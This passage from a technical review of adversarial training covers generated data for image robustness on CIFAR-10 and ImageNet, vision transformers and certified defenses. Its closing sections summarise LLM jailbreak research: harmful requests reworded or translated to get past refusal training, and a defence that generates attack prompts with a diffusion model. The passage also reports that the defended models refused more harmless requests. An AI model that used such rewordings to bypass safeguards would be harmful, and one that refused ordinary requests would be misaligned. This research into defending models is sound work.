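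Researchers could also create a new test set from CIFAR-10 by setting aside 10,000 of the training photographs. They would have to retrain the generator as well as the classifiers, because the existing generators learned from all 50,000. To check the 1% result, they would only need to select generated images by their similarity to one half of the test set and compare robust accuracy on the two halves. If accuracy were equally high on both, the selected images would simply be good training images. If it were high only on the half used for selection, the advantage would come from choosing images similar to those test images.

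Deliberately adding test images to a generator's training data would show how large an effect a real leak can have. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence* makes a similar comparison for language models, between training on synthetic data that resembles a benchmark and training on the test set itself. For CIFAR-10, one could train two generators on the same number of photographs, include the test images in only one training set, and compare classifiers trained on each generator's images.

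## Larger images, transformers, certified guarantees and language models (2021–2026)

Most of these results come from images of 32 by 32 pixels. The usual benchmark for larger images is ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs. Networks normally receive them at 224 by 224 pixels, and attacks usually have an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. When Gowal and colleagues added generated images in 2021, robust accuracy on ImageNet rose by only 0.86 points, from 44.44% to 45.30%, compared with a gain of 6.3 points from a million DDPM images on CIFAR-10. Other changes to ImageNet training helped far more, and some needed no new images.

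### Getting more from ImageNet's own photographs

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, kept the training set and changed the network and the training procedure. They compared vision transformers (ViT) with ConvNeXt, a modernized residual network. Both normally begin by cutting the image into separate patches. Singh and colleagues replaced this step with a few convolutional layers, called a convolutional stem. They then made three changes to training, one after another:

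1. They started from a network already trained on clean ImageNet images instead of from random parameters.
2. They added heavy augmentation, which combined RandAugment, CutMix, mixup and random erasing.
3. They extended adversarial training from 50 to 300 epochs.

The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack after each change:

| Network | Random start, crops only | Pretrained start | Heavy augmentation added | 300 epochs |
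|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

The three changes together added 11 to 14 points without any new photographs, so the standard procedure had left much of the training set's information unused on ImageNet too.

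Heavy augmentation added about 5 points for ConvNeXt but nothing for the transformer after 50 epochs. It may have helped the transformer in the longer runs, but the comparison includes no 300-epoch run with crops alone.

Earlier researchers had found that heavy augmentation could make adversarial training on ImageNet collapse. It also failed for Singh and colleagues when they started from random parameters, but became usable when they started from a pretrained model. On CIFAR-10, weight averaging had similarly made CutMix usable, but in their ImageNet experiments averaging had little or no effect on robustness. One possible reason is that their short runs used each image only 50 times, compared with 400 in a typical CIFAR-10 run, so robust overfitting had less opportunity to develop.

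Larger networks raised the scores further. A ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem reached 57.7%, and 59.4% when tested on images at 320 pixels instead of 224. The best result with ImageNet photographs alone was 59.6%, which Liu and colleagues (2023) obtained with Swin-L, a transformer with 197 million parameters. These figures come from the comparison in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), who then tried adding far more photographs.

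### A billion photographs from the web

Adversarial training on a billion images would normally take too much computation. Wang, Li and colleagues reduced the computation by splitting training into two stages. In the long first stage, the network receives images shrunk to 112 pixels or less, and the attack takes only one or two steps. In the short second stage, the images are full size and the attack takes three steps. For a medium-sized transformer, ViT-B, shrinking the images in the first stage cut the computation to a quarter and lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the second stage, the same network's robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

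Web photographs come with captions instead of class labels, so the method uses a fixed, pretrained text encoder to turn each caption into a list of features. It trains the image network to produce matching features, while the attack perturbs the photograph to break the match.

The next table helps separate the effects of the network, the photographs and the length of training. ImageNet-21K is a larger collection of about 13 million labeled photographs. LAION-400M and DataComp-1B come from the web. ViT-L and ViT-H are progressively larger transformers. Robust accuracy is measured against 20-step PGD.

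| Network | Photographs | Images in the first stage, counting repeats | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K added | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K added | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
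| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K added | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M added | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B added | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

With training on ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-B to ViT-H added only 2.4 points, almost all of them between ViT-B and ViT-L. Using more varied photographs added only 1.4 points to ViT-L when the length of training stayed the same. Tripling the length of the first training stage on those photographs added another 2.2 points, whereas longer training on ImageNet alone had brought diminishing returns.

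Training ViT-H on DataComp-1B instead of ImageNet, with 20 times as many images in the first stage, added 13.3 points. Most of the total gain therefore came from new photographs and longer training together. In 2023, longer training on CIFAR-10 had likewise improved results when 20 million generated images were used, but worsened them without those images.

How a network uses the extra photographs also matters. Singh and colleagues found no benefit from starting with a network trained on clean ImageNet-21K images instead of ImageNet alone. When Wang, Li and colleagues attacked the ImageNet-21K photographs during training and also trained for longer, robust accuracy rose by 3.6 points for ViT-L and 5.6 points for ViT-H. The two groups used different networks and procedures, but their results fit the theory that robustness requires training on more attacked examples.

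Their largest network, a billion-parameter transformer called ViT-g, reached 71.0% under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above Swin-L, with about 12 times the computation. ViT-H reached 69.8% with the same photographs, so the last increase in network size added only 1.2 points. A small part of the lead over Swin-L may come from image size, because ViT-g and ViT-H had a final round of training at 336 pixels.

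Training on web photographs also improved resistance to a type of attack not used in training. Under an ℓ2 attack with a perturbation limit of 2, ViT-g was 70.4% accurate, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier network in the comparison.

### Generated images return to ImageNet

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report what appears to be the highest published robust accuracy on ImageNet, 71.54%, in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. They trained on generated images at a large scale, so such images can help more on larger photographs than they did in 2021, when the gain was small. The loss swung up and down during training, which led to overfitting, and they propose ways to reduce this.

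Their lead over ViT-g is half a point. RobustBench scores ImageNet networks on 5,000 test photographs, so the standard error is about 0.6 points and the two results are practically tied. Wu, Huang and colleagues credit larger networks as well as synthetic data, and the score doesn't show how much each contributed. As with Tiny ImageNet, it also matters whether the generator was trained on photographs from outside ImageNet.

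Huang and colleagues, who used a diffusion model's internal features to guide the classifier, combined several of these approaches on ImageNet. They started with a ViT-B and a ConvNeXt-B that had pretrained DINOv3 parameters, and trained them with 4 million generated images of 256 by 256 pixels. The diffusion features therefore improved a procedure that was already strong.

### Vision transformers on CIFAR

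Transformers did better than convolutional networks on ImageNet only when they had enough data. Wang, Li and colleagues found that ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 1.7 points on ImageNet alone, but ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L by 3.7 points when both had LAION-400M. On CIFAR-10, where 50,000 photographs are far too few for a transformer, Wide ResNets had held the records for years.

Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), supplied the missing data with the 50 million EDM images of 2023. They kept most of that year's procedure, including the TRADES loss and weight averaging, and cut each image into patches of 2 by 2 pixels. To see how much the transformer depended on generated images, they varied the original share while keeping the length of training at 1,000 epochs. These are results for ViT-B/2, with 85 million parameters,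 under PGD-40 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255:

| Original share of each batch | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 90% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 80% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 20% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 10% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 0% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Generated images raised robust accuracy by almost 17 points and clean accuracy by 17. When they made up a tenth of each batch, they raised clean accuracy by nearly 12 points. The network trained without original photographs was 0.2 points less robust than the best one, so the originals contributed almost nothing directly once the generator had learned from them. Part of the gain may come from avoiding robust overfitting, because Wu, Song and colleagues always evaluated the final checkpoint.

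Under AutoAttack, the comparison with the 2023 record also separates the network from the length of training:

| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16, 2023 record | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
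| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | about 75.0% |

With the same images and training length, replacing the Wide ResNet with a somewhat larger transformer added 1.5 points. Training five times as long added another 2.8, bringing the transformer's score above the 73.71% that led RobustBench in April 2026. The transformer and the RobustBench leader both processed about 500 million images, counting repeats, but the transformer had fewer parameters and used only 50 million different generated images instead of 300 million. The 2024 scaling laws, which Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to Wide ResNets, therefore can't be used to predict how robust other networks will become.

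The transformers also used a different optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates. This optimizer raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by only 0.11 points, so it doesn't explain the transformer's lead by itself. But the transformer depends on it, because its clean accuracy reached only 75.06% with the usual optimizer.

On CIFAR-100, the advantage was mostly in clean accuracy. ViT-L/2 reached 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy after 6,000 epochs, compared with 75.22% and 42.67% for the 2023 WRN-70-16.

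### Certified training

A certified defense comes with a proof that no perturbation within the limit can change the network's prediction on a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that have both a correct prediction and such a proof, so no future attack can lower it.

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, added the EDM images to four methods of this kind, which limit how quickly the network's scores can change with the input. If a perturbation of size s can move each score by at most s, and the highest score leads the next by 1, then no perturbation smaller than 0.5 can change the prediction.

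They used 30% original and 70% generated images in each epoch, the proportions that worked best in a preliminary test. The table gives the best certified accuracy for each method on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Perturbation limit | Original images only | With generated images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 34.25% | 37.53% | 3.28 points |
| SortNet with dropout | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.72% | 41.32% | 1.60 points |
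| SortNet without dropout | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 37.44% | 41.78% | 4.34 points |
| LOT, largest network | ℓ2, 36/255 | 64.53% | 69.05% | 4.52 points |
| GloroNet, largest network | ℓ2, 36/255 | 65.21% | 68.12% | 2.91 points |

The best results beat the previous certified records by 1.39 points under the ℓ∞ limit and 3.95 under the ℓ2 limit. They remain far below the accuracy that adversarially trained models reach against actual attacks. At 8/255, the certified record was 41.78%, while the WRN-70-16 trained on EDM images in the same year reached 70.69% under AutoAttack.

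Increasing the number of generated images from one million to ten million made no clear difference. For the largest LOT network, certified accuracy was 68.93% with one million images, 69.05% with five million and 69.03% with ten million. ℓ∞-dist Net did slightly better with one million. Altstidl and colleagues estimate that changing the random seed or a minor setting can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, more than any of these differences.

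Longer training helped more, but only with generated images. Increasing training from 200 to 600 epochs raised the largest LOT network's accuracy from 67.47% to 69.05% with five million generated images, but slightly lowered it without them.

The gain from generated images was largest for networks with a wide gap between training and test accuracy. Results for SortNet suggest that this is because the images reduce overfitting, as dropout does. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Without generated images, it reduced SortNet's gap from 12.89 to 4.16 points and raised certified accuracy by over 2 points, but it was slightly harmful when generated images were added. Cutout and IDBH had likewise lost their benefit on CIFAR-10 once a million generated images were used.

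Certified training also shows that generated images do more than prevent robust overfitting. With or without them, certified accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point from the best epoch to the last, so there was little overfitting to prevent. Generated images still helped the largest LOT network classify more test images correctly and made SortNet's predictions provably robust to larger perturbations.

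### Language models

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for wordings that get an answer anyway. Adversarial training can teach a model to refuse under attack, but the model may still comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures to small, fixed training sets and cite Schmidt and colleagues' 2018 argument that robustness needs more examples.

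Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training, uses a diffusion language model to create the missing examples. An ordinary language model writes text from left to right, which suits answering a given prompt. A diffusion language model fills in missing text anywhere, so it can start from a response and propose prompts that might have led to it. The method has four steps:

1. It takes harmful responses from an existing safety dataset covering 100 kinds of harmful behavior.
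2. The diffusion model proposes 1,000 prompts for each.
3. A second model scores how harmful the target model's answers to these prompts are, and the method keeps the 16 most effective prompts for each behavior, 1,600 in all.
4. The target model trains on them while an attack perturbs its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model.

With x for a prompt, y for the harmful response and r for a refusal, the objective is

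$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y,\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\big(\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The attack makes the harmful response more likely and the refusal less likely, and training does the reverse. The last term, weighted by λ, penalizes changes in the model's behavior on ordinary conversations.

Hu and colleagues tested two models on 100 harmful behaviors with five attacks. The table gives the share of behaviors for which the diffusion attack succeeded and the share for which at least one of the five did. Continuous adversarial training perturbs embeddings but uses a fixed set of prompts, while MixAT-GCG also trains on text-based attacks. Helpfulness is the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests that may look unsafe.

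| Model | Training | Any attack succeeds | Diffusion attack succeeds | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Original model | 100% | 98% | 66.0% |
| Llama3-8B | Continuous adversarial training | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Llama3-8B | MixAT-GCG | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Llama3-8B | Distributional Adversarial Training | 36% | 32% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original model | 100% | 99% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Continuous adversarial training | 93% | 92% | 54.4% |
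| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT-GCG | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distributional Adversarial Training | 18% | 14% | 46.4% |

These are large gains, but most of them come from one attack that closely resembles the training data, since it also uses a diffusion language model to write prompts. On Llama3-8B, the new method and continuous adversarial training did about equally well against the other four attacks, whose success rates add up to 18% and 17% respectively. On Qwen2.5-14B, the new method did better against three of those four. The main tests don't include translated or past-tense requests, although failures on such requests motivated the work.

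Both models became more robust but also much less willing to answer harmless requests. Llama3-8B's willingness fell as much as it did with continuous adversarial training, while Qwen2.5-14B's fell 8 points more than with that training. Qwen2.5-14B's score on a test of easy science questions also fell, from 86.2% to 81.6%. Hu and colleagues note that their method is also limited because it depends on one class of diffusion models. They suggest trying other ways to approximate the distribution, including unconditional sampling, which had worked for images.

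### What carries over from images

The image and text methods both train against a worst-case change to each example and use a generator to supply examples that a small training set lacks. Neither part is enough alone. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on the generated prompts without perturbing the embeddings, the diffusion attack succeeded for only 23% of behaviors, but an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt succeeded for 88%.

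The quantity and relevance of the training data also matter in both cases. Increasing the number of prompts per behavior from 1 to 16 lowered the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 least effective prompts instead of the most effective ones reduced the share of behaviors that withstood the attack from 78% to 39%, with no change in helpfulness.

Even the theory has a similar form. Hu and colleagues prove that if the loss never exceeds M in size, and the generated prompts differ from natural ones by at most ε on average in total variation (the largest difference in probability for any set of prompts), then

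$$|R_{\text{natural}}-R_{\text{generated}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

where R is the average loss under attack. Like the bound by Sehwag and colleagues for images, this one shows that a sufficiently accurate generator is enough, without showing that any actual generator is accurate enough. Here the gap between theory and practice is wider. The loss grows without limit as the probability of a refusal approaches zero, so M may be very large. The theorem also concerns all the prompts that the diffusion model generates, whereas training uses only the most effective 16 in every 1,000.

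Because the prompts are selected this way, the comparison with images is only an analogy. The prompts are meant to expose failures, so they are more like attacks than ordinary data, whereas the EDM images are meant to look like typical members of their class. The diffusion language model also learned from text far beyond the 100 behaviors, so it adds outside knowledge, as the ImageNet-trained generator did for Tiny ImageNet. Unlike the CIFAR-10 experiments, the result therefore can't show that a generator extracts more from a fixed training set.

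The perturbations also differ. Image attacks are limited to small changes, which should leave the correct label the same. Hu and colleagues limited the number of attack steps but not the size of the change to the embeddings, and the perturbed embeddings need not correspond to any real text. The model has no fixed label to preserve, since it must avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. Measurements such as FID, AutoAttack accuracy and the scaling laws for CIFAR-10 therefore have no direct counterpart here.
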